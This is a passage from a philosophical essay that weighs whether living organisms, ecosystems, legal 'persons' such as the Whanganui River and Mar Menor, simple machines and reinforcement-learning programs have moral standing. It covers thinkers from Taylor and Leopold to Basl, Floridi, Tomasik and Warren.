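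The most practical objection is that nobody could live by the principle, because people have to eat and fight disease. Goodpaster distinguished "regulative" consideration, which beings deserve in principle, from "operative" consideration, which a person can actually give while staying alive and sane. The life principle is regulative. He said it requires "sensitivity and awareness, not suicide", but that it still gives people reason to eat and do research in ways that destroy less life. A surgeon who kills bacteria to save a patient therefore doesn't violate it. But if the bacteria count at all, she has overridden a moral reason not to kill them, and many people will doubt that there was any such reason.

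### From having a good to giving reasons

That doubt concerns the second premise, and Taylor admitted that logic alone does not support it. Someone can say without contradiction that an oak has a good of its own but no inherent worth. Taylor used "inherent worth" to mean that a being's good deserves the consideration of all moral agents, and that they should value the realization of that good as an end in itself. A biocentrist therefore has to give a reason for thinking that a being with a good of its own also has inherent worth.

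Some have tried to do so with thought experiments, two of which Attfield discusses. Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who is about to die and chops down a tree for no good reason. Most people think he acts wrongly, although nobody will miss the tree. John Passmore and Thomas Hill answered that he falls short of a human ideal. Attfield reports the reply that something about the tree must explain why cutting it down counts as vandalism. But the explanation need not be that the tree has a good of its own, because people would also recoil if the last man smashed Michelangelo's *David*, and nothing is good or bad for a block of marble.

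Donald Scherer's example avoids this problem by leaving out the vandal's character. He compared a planet called Lifeless with one called Flora, whose organisms photosynthesize, repair themselves and reproduce but do not perceive anything. Attfield says most people see nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless but judge differently about Flora. This is some evidence for biocentrism, but it is weaker because readers may be thinking of the animals that might evolve on Flora one day. If Flora's sun were going to sterilize the planet next year, some people would still object to destroying it, but probably fewer.

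Taylor based his own argument on a "biocentric outlook" rather than on such reactions. The outlook consists of four beliefs: humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, living things depend on one another, each organism is a teleological centre of life, and the idea that humans are superior by nature is an irrational bias. He argued that a rational and well-informed person who adopts this outlook will find respect for nature the only fitting attitude, much as someone who sees others as persons will find it fitting to respect them. He did not claim to prove that the outlook is true.

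He put most of his effort into arguing that humans are not superior to other living things. Humans are better than monkeys at mathematics, but monkeys are better at climbing trees. People who take skill at mathematics as proof that humans are superior are judging by what is valuable in a human life, which assumes what they want to show. Speed matters more to a cheetah's good than mathematics does.

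Even if all this is correct, it does not show that oaks have inherent worth. Humans may not be superior to stones by a neutral standard either, yet Taylor did not think stones have inherent worth. In his outlook, oaks differ from stones because each oak is a teleological centre of life, which is the first premise again. A person could believe everything ecologists say about trees, give up the idea that humans are superior, and still ask why a tree's good should concern her.

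The philosopher Wayne Sumner questions whether an oak has the right kind of good for moral standing. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault 2018) starts from his critique of objective theories of welfare. Sumner distinguished a being's welfare from its perfection, meaning how good an example of its kind it is. A tall, healthy oak is a fine specimen, but it does not follow that its life is going well *for it*. Only welfare in this sense gives people an obvious reason to act for a being's sake. A biocentrist can reply that drought kills the oak as well as making it a worse specimen, but this will persuade only those who already think that death is bad for something that never feels or wants anything. Critics add that if working well were enough for having interests, machines would have them too. Moosavi writes in *The Function Argument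 for Ascribing Interests* that some philosophers call this the Problem of Scope.

Sentientists have a similar gap to close, because "this hurts the dog" does not logically imply "I have a reason to stop it". Korsgaard closed it by asking people whether they would mind being tortured after losing their reason. The equivalent question for oaks is whether you would care, just before permanently losing consciousness, if your body then stayed healthy for twenty years or slowly wasted away. Many people would care only for the sake of their relatives, even though their bodies would still be alive and could do well or badly as organisms. The biological good that people share with oaks therefore seems to matter to them much less than the good they share with dogs, and perhaps not at all.

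None of this refutes biocentrism, but it means that the step from "has a good" to "its good gives us reasons" depends mostly on a direct judgement that living things matter. Flora, the best test of that judgement, supports it only modestly.

### How much a living thing would count

Taylor held that all living things have equal inherent worth. In *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, VanDeVeer agrees that every living thing has standing but finds it preposterous to say that a paramecium, a mole rat, a member of Congress and the last panda are equal in worth. He points out that Taylor avoids the most alarming consequences by adding five priority principles, including ones on self-defence and fairness. These allow a person to kill a mosquito that threatens her, but never on the ground that she is worth more than the mosquito. VanDeVeer asks why anyone should assume equality and then work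 so hard to avoid what it implies.

His alternative gives weight to being alive, being sentient and having rational autonomy. A being that is merely alive has some intrinsic value, but it may be close to zero, so there is normally no strong presumption against killing a fruit fly or an azalea. He adds that even a tiny creature can matter a great deal for other reasons. For example, biologists had to create a new phylum for *Nanaloricus mysticus*, which is about a hundredth of an inch long.

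This makes biocentrism much easier to live by, but it creates a problem when many organisms are harmed. VanDeVeer insists that the number harmed matters, and he criticizes Regan for a principle under which a million pigs would be sacrificed to save one human. Suppose a course of antibiotics kills a hundred billion bacteria and cures a sore throat. If the bacteria's value adds up, the treatment is justified only if each bacterium counts for less than a hundred-billionth of a sore throat. VanDeVeer's three considerations do not distinguish an oak from a bacterium, since both are alive and neither is sentient or autonomous. If the two count equally and the treatment is justified, the harm to a million felled oaks counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of a sore throat.

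A biocentrist can avoid this by saying that oaks matter far more than bacteria, perhaps because they are more complex, or that no number of bacteria could outweigh a human interest. Both answers are consistent, but each needs a defence. Without such a defence, life may be sufficient for moral standing and still make almost no difference to how we should treat a forest.

### Whether a lake can have a good

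Many people who want to protect a forest care more about the whole than about each tree. Goodpaster noticed that his definition of life might apply to larger systems, including the biosystem of the planet. He expected critics to treat this as a reason to reject the definition, but he accepted the implication. He said there was some evidence that the biosystem regulates itself, and he saw no reason why only medium-sized things like organisms should deserve consideration.

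In his 1981 article, Taylor also says that populations and communities have a good, but he defines it partly through the average good of their members. Wolves that kill the sickest deer raise the average health of the herd, but they don't benefit the deer they kill. According to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, his later book gave standing only to individual organisms, because he thought only individuals are alive.

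In 1988, Harley Cahen raised the main objection to giving ecosystems moral standing. He granted, at least for the sake of argument, that plants have interests because they pursue goals. But he distinguished a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do, and argued that only goals can give rise to interests. An ecosystem may look as if it is trying to stay stable when its stability is only a by-product.

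Suppose a storm washes fertilizer into a small lake. Algae multiply and turn the water green. Water fleas, tiny crustaceans that eat algae, have plenty of food, so they multiply too. Soon they eat the algae faster than the algae can grow, and the water clears. Most of the fleas then starve, and by autumn the lake looks much as it did before the storm.

A dog that overheats also returns to its earlier state, by panting. But dogs pant because panting cooled their ancestors and helped them survive to leave offspring, so the purpose of panting is cooling. A water flea eats because eating kept its ancestors alive. Clearing the water is a side effect of many fleas eating at once, and nothing in the lake happens because it clears the water. Lakes could have stability as a goal if natural selection had favoured whole communities that recover over those that do not. Cahen thought such selection was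 hard to reconcile with mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory, which explained stability in ecosystems by selection among individuals. The difficulty is greatest for Goodpaster's biosystem, since there is only one, and it has no competitors or offspring.

A honeybee colony is a more promising candidate. Colonies reproduce by swarming, and those that keep their nests at the right temperature leave more daughter colonies. Cahen's argument therefore does not exclude every group, and it might no longer exclude ecosystems if biologists found enough selection among whole communities.

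One weakness of the argument is that it makes a being's good depend on its ancestry. John Basl and Ronald Sandler have raised this objection about synthetic organisms. If engineers built an oak that matched a wild one cell for cell, it would be strange if drought could harm only the wild one. A defender of ecosystems might therefore look only at how a system behaves now. The lake recovers from disturbance, so recovery would count as its goal.

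But this argument implausibly implies that cleaning up a polluted lake can harm it. If enough fertilizer enters a shallow lake over many years, algae shade out the plants on the bottom, the bare mud clouds the water, and the lake can stay murky even after the fertilizer stops. The murky state also resists disturbance, so if resisting disturbance shows what a system aims at, the lake aims to stay murky. O'Neill raises a related concern from ecology in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, where he traces the concept to an analogy with machines and says it fits poorly with systems that adapt and may operate far from equilibrium.

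Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He accepts that an ecosystem can function well or badly, and that "healthy" and "degraded" are useful words for this. But he calls stability and resilience functional goods and argues that an ecosystem has no welfare, because there is no subject for whom things go better or worse. A biocentrist cannot easily use this argument, since an oak is not a subject of experience either. She needs Cahen's argument, or something like it, to grant moral standing to a tree but not to a forest.

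### Leopold, Callicott and Rolston

Other philosophers, known as holists, argue that ecosystems matter without claiming that they are like organisms. They follow Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist who set out a "land ethic" in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). According to his best-known maxim, an action is right if it helps preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, and wrong if it does the opposite. This community includes soil and water as well as plants and animals, and Leopold thought people should see themselves as its members rather than its conquerors.

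J. Baird Callicott gave the land ethic a philosophical basis. *How ecological collectives are morally considerable* summarizes his case, which starts from David Hume's view that morality rests on sentiments, adds Charles Darwin's account of how these evolved, and ends with Leopold's extension of them to the land. Darwin thought that early humans who felt loyal to their tribes did better than those who did not. People therefore have feelings for groups as well as individuals, and once ecology teaches them that they belong to a biotic community, they can come to feel loyal to it too.

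This explains how someone could care about a marsh for its own sake, but it does not show that they should. People are also loyal to football clubs and empires, and the strength of their feelings does not settle whether clubs and empires have moral standing.

Passmore objected that a community creates obligations only if its members have common interests and recognize duties to one another, and bacteria recognize no duties. That condition is too strict, since newborns recognize no duties either. Rolston (1987), in *Duties to Ecosystems*, thinks it is also the wrong kind of condition. He concedes that an ecosystem has no genome or brain, that it does not defend itself against injury, and that an oak-hickory forest has no *telos*, or goal. But he calls it a category mistake to conclude that ecosystems do not count morally, because people who look for a single centre of control are judging a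 community as if it were an organism.

Rolston argues that they should look for a system that produces and sustains many kinds of life. Milkweed contains a poison that monarch caterpillars have evolved to tolerate. The poison protects the butterflies from blue jays, though clever jays learn to strip off the wings and legs, where it is most concentrated. No organism planned this. Each became what it is by adapting to the others, so Rolston thinks it makes no sense to admire the jay but treat the system that shaped it as mere background. He counts an ecosystem as real because its patterns affect how its members live, just as an organism coordinates its heart and lungs.

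Rolston's reply weakens Cahen's objection, which shows only that ecosystems lack one kind of good. If having such a good is sufficient for standing but not necessary, ecosystems may have standing on another basis, but Rolston has to say what that basis is. Newman argues that causes need not share the value of their effects, so an ecosystem that gives rise to valuable organisms need not be valuable in itself. Rolston can answer that the creative process is admirable and not just its results. But Newman distinguishes valuing something for its own sake from thinking that someone could wrong it, and admiration supports only the former. People can admire a cathedral, for example, without thinking that anyone could wrong it. If nothing is good or bad for a forest, it is unclear what a duty to the forest would require anyone to do for its sake.

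Leopold's maxim that people should preserve integrity and stability seems to answer this, but ecologists have become less confident that ecosystems have much of either. BBVA OpenMind lists Leopold, Callicott, Rolston and Taylor among those who relied on some version of the balance of nature, though Taylor denied that this balance is itself a moral norm. Not all critics reject stability entirely. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* grants that species adapt to disturbance and to one another, as when trees on hurricane-prone islands evolve thicker trunks, and that many features of natural systems last a long time by human standards.

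Rolston describes how a lake can disappear. Water plants invade its edges, dead matter collects, marsh plants replace the water plants, and eventually the bog fills and trees move in. Someone with a duty to keep the lake stable would have to stop this, while Rolston values the whole sequence. Callicott later revised Leopold's maxim so that an action is right if it disturbs the community only at normal scales of space and time. This allows ecosystems to change, but it also seems to allow a logging company to clear as much forest as a hurricane would flatten, provided it does so no more often than hurricanes come.

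Holism also worries people who care about individual animals, and Regan called it "environmental fascism". Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, describes holism as the view that the good of the whole takes precedence over the interests of its parts, and objects that only the parts are sentient. Read literally, Leopold's maxim makes it right to shoot deer that are eating a forest's seedlings. Humans do far more damage than deer, so critics have asked what the maxim implies about humans.

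Rolston replies that the land ethic adds duties to ecosystems and leaves duties to people as they were. He thinks it may be proper to let deer in Montana starve in a hard winter after their numbers grew too large, but monstrous to let people starve in a drought. This protects humans but does little for the deer. He says standards of justice and charity do not apply within amoral nature, which is true of what wolves do to deer. But a ranger deciding whether to put out hay is a moral agent, and the deer's suffering gives her a reason to help them, whatever the forest needs. That reason may be outweighed, for instance if feeding the herd now would mean more starvation next year.

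The worry about individuals is about how much ecosystems count, and it does not show that ecosystems have no standing. Newman gives an example in which a government bans hunting and clearing, for the forest's own sake, in a rainforest where an Indigenous community has lived for generations. He says the government cannot work out what to do just by declaring both the forest and the people intrinsically valuable. That is true, but the same problem arises when two groups of people have conflicting claims, and nobody concludes that one of the groups does not matter.

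### Rivers and lagoons as legal persons

Some governments have given ecosystems legal rights, though philosophers still disagree about whether ecosystems have moral standing. Stone proposed the idea in 1972, in the article that later became *Should Trees Have Standing?* Under ordinary law, if a factory polluted a river, a farmer downstream might sue for her own losses, but the court would ignore the damage to the river, and any compensation would go to her. Stone suggested that a guardian should be able to sue in the river's name, that the court should take the river's injuries into account, and that the remedy should benefit the river. He pointed out that the law already treats companies and ships as persons for some purposes.

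New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 describes the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" and makes it a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people act on its behalf, one chosen by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes connected with the river. The Act left existing private rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's headwaters.

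Spain followed with Law 19/2022, which gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon in Murcia, and to its basin. Fertilizer from farms had fed algal blooms there, and large numbers of fish died in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed the petition that led to the law. It gives the lagoon rights to exist, to evolve naturally, and to be protected and restored, and it allows anyone to go to court on the lagoon's behalf. The political party Vox challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024.

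Legal and moral standing are independent, so neither law shows that an ecosystem matters for its own sake. The New Zealand Act settled a long dispute over how the Crown had treated the Whanganui tribes, who regard the river as an ancestor. Respect for the tribes would justify much of the Act even if the river had no moral standing.

These laws also do not settle what is good for an ecosystem. In the 1970s, engineers widened a channel between the Mar Menor and the Mediterranean, which made the lagoon less salty and let new species in. A guardian who asks a court to restore the lagoon has to choose between its condition before the channel was widened and its condition before the algae. Ecologists can advise her on how to reach either state, but they cannot tell her which would be better for the lagoon unless the lagoon has a good of its own.

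## Simple machines

An engineer chooses each part of a thermostat for what it does. If natural selection gives an oak a good of its own by favouring parts for what they do, the engineer's choices seem to give the thermostat a good of its own too. John Basl and Ronald Sandler developed this argument in 2013 while writing about synthetic organisms, which are both living things and artifacts. The argument is a serious problem for biocentrists because few of them want to say that thermostats matter for their own sake.

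### From maples to can openers

Basl and Sandler wanted to explain why sunlight is good for a maple without appealing to anyone's wishes. Like Cahen, they appealed to natural selection. Maples have leaves because leaves captured sunlight for earlier maples, so capturing sunlight is what the leaves are for. With the biocentrist's moral premise added as step 7, the argument is:

1. The parts of a mindless organism exist because natural selection favoured them for their effects.
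2. If a thing's parts exist because of selection for their effects, the thing is goal-directed.
3. If a thing is goal-directed, it has a good of its own.
4. Therefore, mindless organisms have a good of their own.
5. The parts of almost every artifact exist because people selected them for their effects.
6. Therefore, almost every artifact has a good of its own.
7. Whatever has a good of its own has moral standing.
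8. Therefore, almost every artifact has moral standing.

A biocentrist who gives up step 2 or step 3 to exclude artifacts also loses this explanation of the maple's good, and Basl and Sandler doubt that there is another. They accept that, on this explanation, a thing's good depends on its ancestry, so a flower formed by pure chance would have no good of its own. They do not accept step 7, because they think having a good of one's own is necessary but not sufficient for moral standing.

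Basl, in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), uses the argument against biocentrism. He claims that biocentrists have no grounds for caring about the welfare of mindless organisms while ignoring the same kind of welfare in artifacts, so they ought to extend their view to everything goal-directed. He calls the extended view "teleocentrism" and rejects it. He thinks that oaks and can openers both have a welfare, but that neither kind of welfare matters morally. Dunnington, in a review of the same title, restates the argument as a dilemma in which biocentrists must either deny that mindless organisms have a welfare or explain it by something that corkscrews and computers share.

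The argument has the following results for three simple machines. The third is a small reinforcement-learning program, which adjusts its choices in response to numerical rewards.

| Machine | Goal | Feedback | What would count as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeping a room at the chosen temperature | A sensor turns the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough | Corroded contacts, or a candle burning just below the sensor |
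| Can opener | Cutting the lids off cans | None, since the cook makes all the corrections | Rust, or a blunt cutting wheel |
| Pole-balancing program | Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | The reward is 0 while the pole stands and −1 when it falls, and the program changes its later moves accordingly | Corrupted code, or perhaps every fall |

The can opener qualifies although it has no feedback, because the argument requires only that someone chose its parts for a purpose. The learning program is harder to judge. Suppose a programmer mistypes the reward as +1 for each fall, and the program learns to drop the pole at once. It is then doing perfectly by its rewards but badly by the programmer's purpose. Basl and Sandler's account seems to favour the programmer's purpose, since that is why the code exists, but learning also selects moves for their effects. If the program has a good of its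 own, it is strange that we have to choose between these two standards before we can say what that good is.

### Rejecting the result as absurd

Most people who reach step 8 will want to reject one of the premises, most obviously the moral premise in step 7. Basl supports rejecting it with a variation on Routley's last man thought experiment. The last woman on Earth is about to die and wonders whether to destroy her remaining artifacts first. Basl thinks she has no duty to spare them, and most readers will readily agree.

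Moosavi replies that the absurdity of the conclusion shows that some premise is false, but not which one. The artifacts may have interests that do not matter, as Basl believes, or they may have no interests. If they have none, the mistake is in step 2 or step 3, and the oak might still have standing.

Basl and Sandler suspect that people resist the idea that artifacts have a good of their own mainly because they fear its moral implications. They say that sitting in water would still be bad for cast-iron pans even if humans had died out. But rust ruins a pan for cooking, and if nobody will ever cook again, it is hard to see why that would be bad for the pan.

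*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), an earlier paper by the same author, Basl, argues that the interests of mindless things never make a practical difference. Contraception frustrates the purpose of a person's reproductive organs, but her wish not to have children takes priority. Basl also thinks that biologists could permissibly grow and destroy a million trees to learn how plant life began, provided nobody else suffered. These examples show that the interests of mindless things are easily outweighed, which a biocentrist like VanDeVeer could accept. The case of the last woman is a better test of whether those interests count at all, because she has almost nothing to gain.

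Giving up step 7 removes one argument for the oak's standing but does not show that the oak has no standing. Dunnington notes that biocentrists could look for a basis other than welfare, and that theists could say that only divine selection gives a thing the relevant kind of purpose.

### Refining the condition

Many biocentrists have instead looked for a further requirement that oaks meet and thermostats do not. A good way to test such a requirement is to apply it to a synthetic bacterium that chemists design and build from nonliving materials, and to a mining robot that makes and fits its own spare parts.

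Gary Varner requires that the purposes come from natural selection. This excludes the robot, but it also excludes the bacterium, even though acid would destroy it just as it would destroy a wild one. As Moosavi reports, the requirement may also let in things that nobody wants to include, because Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals can replicate and undergo natural selection.

Requiring metabolism would include the bacterium and exclude the robot, as most biocentrists want. But they need to say why metabolism matters, since the robot also takes in energy and materials and uses them to replace worn parts. If the only difference is that the bacterium does this with the chemistry of living things, Basl and Sandler can object that the requirement just restates the claim that living things are special.

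Self-maintenance is easier to defend as a requirement, because a thing that maintains itself seems to have something at stake. This requirement excludes the can opener and the thermostat, which regulates the room's temperature but does nothing to preserve itself. The synthetic bacterium qualifies, but so does the mining robot. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, criticizes Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and considers an account of this kind, on which purposes depend on how a system is organised now.

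Critics answer that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves too. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it. Defenders have therefore added that the system must have distinct parts that each contribute to the whole, but Justin Garson found a counterexample to this version. In panic disorder, one attack makes a person watch her body anxiously for signs of another. She also avoids the place where it happened, so she never learns that the place is safe. Each habit helps keep the disorder going, yet nobody thinks the disorder benefits.

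Paul Taylor's requirement concerns where the purposes come from. In his 1986 book he wrote that a machine's goals are "derivative", while a living thing's are "original". Basl and Sandler distinguish two things this could mean. The first is that a machine exists only because people have a use for it. But the same is true of a field of corn, and a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. The second is that nobody can explain a machine's goals without mentioning its designer's intentions. Basl and Sandler reply with the example of a child whose parents have shaped her genes and upbringing so that she will want to be a musician. Her ambition is still her own even though her parents' intentions explain it.

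The example of the child shows that a goal can belong to someone even if another person gave it to her. But the goal is hers because she wants to play music, and neither a can opener nor a bacterium wants anything. Someone can therefore accept what Basl and Sandler say about the child and still doubt that a can opener's purpose is its own.

Moosavi's version of Taylor's requirement is better. She starts from a disputed theory of functions, which says that something counts as a function only if someone or something benefits from it. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. Without people, the car would have no functions. A heart's function does not depend on people, since the animal itself benefits. Even a Merino sheep, which farmers bred for its wool, has legs and a heart that benefit the sheep.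 The synthetic bacterium similarly has parts that help it survive, whatever its makers wanted.

This excludes can openers and thermostats for a good reason, but it does not settle the case of the robot. While the mine is open, the robot's repairs benefit the mining company. Suppose the company closes and the robot keeps repairing itself for a century. Either the repairs no longer have a function, or the robot now benefits from them. To decide between these answers, we must already know whether the robot can benefit from anything. The same is true of the bacterium, although people more readily assume that it can benefit. Moosavi acknowledges that we cannot use her argument to work out independently which things have interests. Her argument makes explicit what biologists may already assume when they talk about the functions of an organism's parts.

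### Accepting a very small claim

A biocentrist can also accept that artifacts have standing but hold that they count for very little. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* arranges moral status as a pyramid, with moral agents at the top, sentient beings below them, and beings that have a good of their own but no sentience at the bottom, where status is minimal. Oaks are on the bottom level, and if step 6 is correct, can openers are too.

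This is consistent but has implausible consequences. Throwing away a blunt can opener would need a justification, while throwing away a fingernail would not. Almost any justification would do, such as wanting the space in the drawer, but most people think none is needed. It doesn't help to say that the claim is too small to notice, because the last woman has no competing interest that could hide it.

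Accepting that can openers have standing also does little to protect oaks. If an oak has standing because of a property it shares with a can opener, that property gives us no reason to protect the oak more than the can opener. A biocentrist can add that oaks are more complex, or that they maintain themselves, but then she has to show that this difference matters morally, which she also had to do when she tried to exclude can openers altogether. Another question is whether many tiny moral claims could add up to a large one.

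### Floridi and the value of information

Luciano Floridi's case for valuing machines does not rely on their purposes. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), he looks for the most general set of attributes that gives something intrinsic value, and without which it would be worthless. He concludes that a thing needs only to be an information object, roughly a cluster of information. Everything that exists fits this description, so thermostats, stones and computer files all have minimal worth. In his ethics, people should avoid causing "entropy", by which he means the corruption or destruction of information objects, not entropy in physics.

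Floridi presents this as a way to complete the work of environmental ethics, which extended concern from humans to animals and plants but kept a bias towards living things. His condition is meant to be necessary as well as sufficient, but it excludes nothing, so someone who accepts it need not worry about having overlooked a being that matters. However, it does not distinguish a person from a pebble, so what people normally want to know about how to treat them depends on further principles about degrees of worth.

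Brey's *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008) objects that Floridi has given no convincing argument that everything has intrinsic value. Doyle's *A critique of information ethics* (2010) similarly denies that Floridi has shown why moral concern should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. These criticisms seem right. Philosophers who argued for including animals could point to pain, and biocentrists can at least point to the harm that drought and disease do to living things. The fact that moral concern has widened in the past is no reason to include pebbles unless something about pebbles gives people a reason to care.

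It is also unclear what would be good or bad for an information object. Floridi would count overwriting a photograph with random numbers as corruption, and it is corruption for anyone who wanted the photograph. But the random numbers are an information object too, and recovering the photograph would destroy them. To say that only one of these changes is harmful, Floridi needs a standard that does not depend on what people want to keep.

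### Tomasik and simple learning programs

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that the learning programs of the time already deserved a very small amount of moral consideration. He does not need a new criterion of standing, because he thinks only the welfare of sentient beings matters. He argues that sentience comes in degrees, and that simple reinforcement learners carry out rudimentary forms of the mental operations on which an animal's welfare depends.

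His evidence includes a close match between a common learning method and the brain. After each move, the program calculates how much better or worse things went than it had predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V(s) is the total reward it had predicted from its previous position, and V(s′) is its prediction from the new one. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the pole-balancing program had predicted −0.2, but the pole tilts and the prediction drops to −0.5. The pole has not fallen yet, so r is 0. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0 − 0.495 + 0.2, or −0.295. The program lowers its estimate of the earlier position and becomes less likely to repeat the move. Neuroscientists have found that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain carry a very similar signal.

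Tomasik also describes a robot with sensors for light, heat and energy. It selects the reading furthest from normal, broadcasts it to the rest of its program, stores it and reports it when asked. This roughly meets the criteria of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though most people would say that such a simple robot feels nothing.

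He gives such machines little moral weight. He suggests that a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more per update than a learning program, though he admits that he made the number up. But because computers run updates very quickly, he guesses that the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that sentience comes in degrees. Tomasik supports it by pointing out that if sentience had appeared suddenly during evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child. That is unlikely, but a gradual beginning does not mean that everything is slightly sentient. There is no exact point where a plain becomes a hill, yet most plains are not slightly hilly. Tomasik also says that we decide how to define consciousness, much as we decide what to call a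 table. If so, a person who reserves the word for animals makes no mistake, and it is hard to see how she could be wronging a program.

Tomasik compares building the robot to gaming a test, since an engineer can build a simple machine to satisfy almost any single criterion of consciousness. He infers that the machine is a little conscious, but it is at least as reasonable to infer that the criterion was only a sign of consciousness. When a crab learns to avoid a place where it was hurt, its behavior is evidence of pain partly because nobody built the crab to pass the test.

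Even the match with dopamine is weaker evidence of welfare than it looks. Once an animal has learned that a sound predicts food, its dopamine rises when it hears the sound and not when it eats, though eating is presumably the pleasant part. Tomasik reports this and concludes that learning differs from liking. Liking more plausibly matters for welfare, but learning is the operation that programs most clearly share with animals. He suggests that the reward r might correspond to liking, but r is just a number that the programmer supplies.

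He shows that we can learn little from that number. Suppose each run of the pole-balancing program lasts exactly 100 steps, and the programmer adds 2 to every reward. Every total rises by 200 whatever the program does, so the best moves stay the same. But all the rewards become positive, when none were before. If negative rewards were suffering and positive ones were pleasure, the programmer could abolish the suffering without changing the program's behaviour. Tomasik finds this absurd. He prefers to say that suffering is what a being tries to get away from, but admits that nobody can tell whether the program is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

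Tomasik thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution before running vast numbers of such programs. Basl draws nearly the opposite lesson in his 2014 paper, arguing that people are not to blame for frustrating a machine if they cannot possibly find out what it likes or dislikes. This argument excuses people for their ignorance, but it does not show that the machine has no moral standing.

Tomasik also makes a separate, more cautious argument that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to these programs being conscious. As with Chalmers's zombies, a small chance that a program matters may be a reason to treat it with care, whether or not it has any standing.

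### Whether minimal agency is enough

Shelly Kagan counts agency as sufficient for moral standing, so an agent could qualify even if we were unsure what it feels. He takes agency to include setting goals as well as pursuing them. The pole-balancing program pursues a goal and improves with practice, but it did not set that goal.

There is also disagreement about whether such machines are agents. Brett Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes. Some only react to their inputs, some also have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and some change their own rules in response to what has happened. The researchers propose that only systems in the third class can be agents. They put ordinary thermostats in the reactive class, even ones that adjust their own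 threshold, though they count some feedback-controlled thermostats as having memory. The pole-balancing program seems to meet their condition for agency, since its experience changes how it responds to the same pole position.

Passing does not make the program an agent, because the researchers offer the condition as necessary but not sufficient. They don't address moral standing except to say that two systems can have the same informational properties without being morally equivalent. This distinction is sensible, since a property can be useful for classifying machines without giving anyone a reason to care about them.

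The reasons for thinking that Vulcans or Artemis have standing do not apply to the program either. Mogensen's Artemis judges what is worthwhile, whereas the program only estimates future rewards. In his 2014 paper, Basl gives a similar example of a self-driving car's software that classifies itself as driving a real car when it is running in a simulation. A person who discovered that her life was a simulation might think she had lost something important. Basl finds it unnatural to say that the software is worse off, because it has no attitudes towards anything, including whether its road is real.

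## Theories with several criteria, and theories with none

Each criterion so far has had trouble with some case. Rational agency leaves out newborns, sentience leaves out Vulcans, and having a good of one's own seems to let in can openers. A philosopher who finds several criteria attractive can hold that meeting any one of them is enough for moral standing. A dog might then have standing because it feels, an oak because it is alive, and Artemis because she directs her own life.

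Many beings meet more than one condition. An adult human is alive, sentient and a moral agent. If being alive already gives her standing, being sentient cannot give her more, since standing has no degrees, but it may raise her status or give people further reasons to act for her sake. If critics refuted the claim that life is sufficient, her sentience would still give her standing, whereas the oak would lose its only basis for it.

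### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren developed the best-known theory with several criteria. Warren (1997) argues that no property is adequate as the sole criterion and proposes seven principles. She uses "moral status" for both standing and its degree, and her principles cover both. The table follows the summary in *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status*.

| Principle | What it says | What it depends on |
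|---|---|---|
| Respect for Life | Nobody may kill or harm a living organism without a good reason | Being alive |
| Anti-Cruelty | Nobody may kill a sentient being or make it suffer unless there is no other feasible way to reach an important goal | Sentience |
| Agent's Rights | Moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty | Moral agency |
| Human Rights | Sentient humans who are not moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities | Being human, as well as sentience |
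| Ecological | Organisms that are important to their ecosystems have a stronger status than their own properties would give them, and species and habitats may too | Role in an ecosystem |
| Interspecific | Animals that live in a community with humans have a stronger status than their own properties would give them | Membership of a mixed community |
| Transitivity of Respect | Moral agents should respect one another's attributions of status, as far as this is feasible and permissible | Other people's attitudes |

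Life, sentience and moral agency are a being's own properties. Warren classes the other four principles as relational, though the Human Rights Principle also requires a capacity for sentience. Relations usually add to a being's existing status. For example, a squirrel that spreads seeds would still matter if it didn't. But a habitat is neither alive nor sentient, so any standing it has comes entirely from its relations.

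The principles limit one another. For example, any good reason that the other six principles allow can override Respect for Life. Warren needs these limits because she rejects the view of Albert Schweitzer, who thought people should revere all life equally and would not tear a leaf from a tree. She argues that a society could not practise medicine if it regarded killing microorganisms as murder, and would soon be too violent to survive if it regarded murder as no worse than killing microorganisms.

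### A pet dog, a wild rat and a rare plant

A pet dog and a wild rat are alive and sentient, so Respect for Life and Anti-Cruelty protect them both. The dog also belongs to a human household, which gives it a stronger status under the Interspecific Principle. If both animals have broken legs and are in equal pain, the theory implies that people have more reason to help the dog. A pet rat would have the same advantage, and would presumably lose it if it escaped and went wild.

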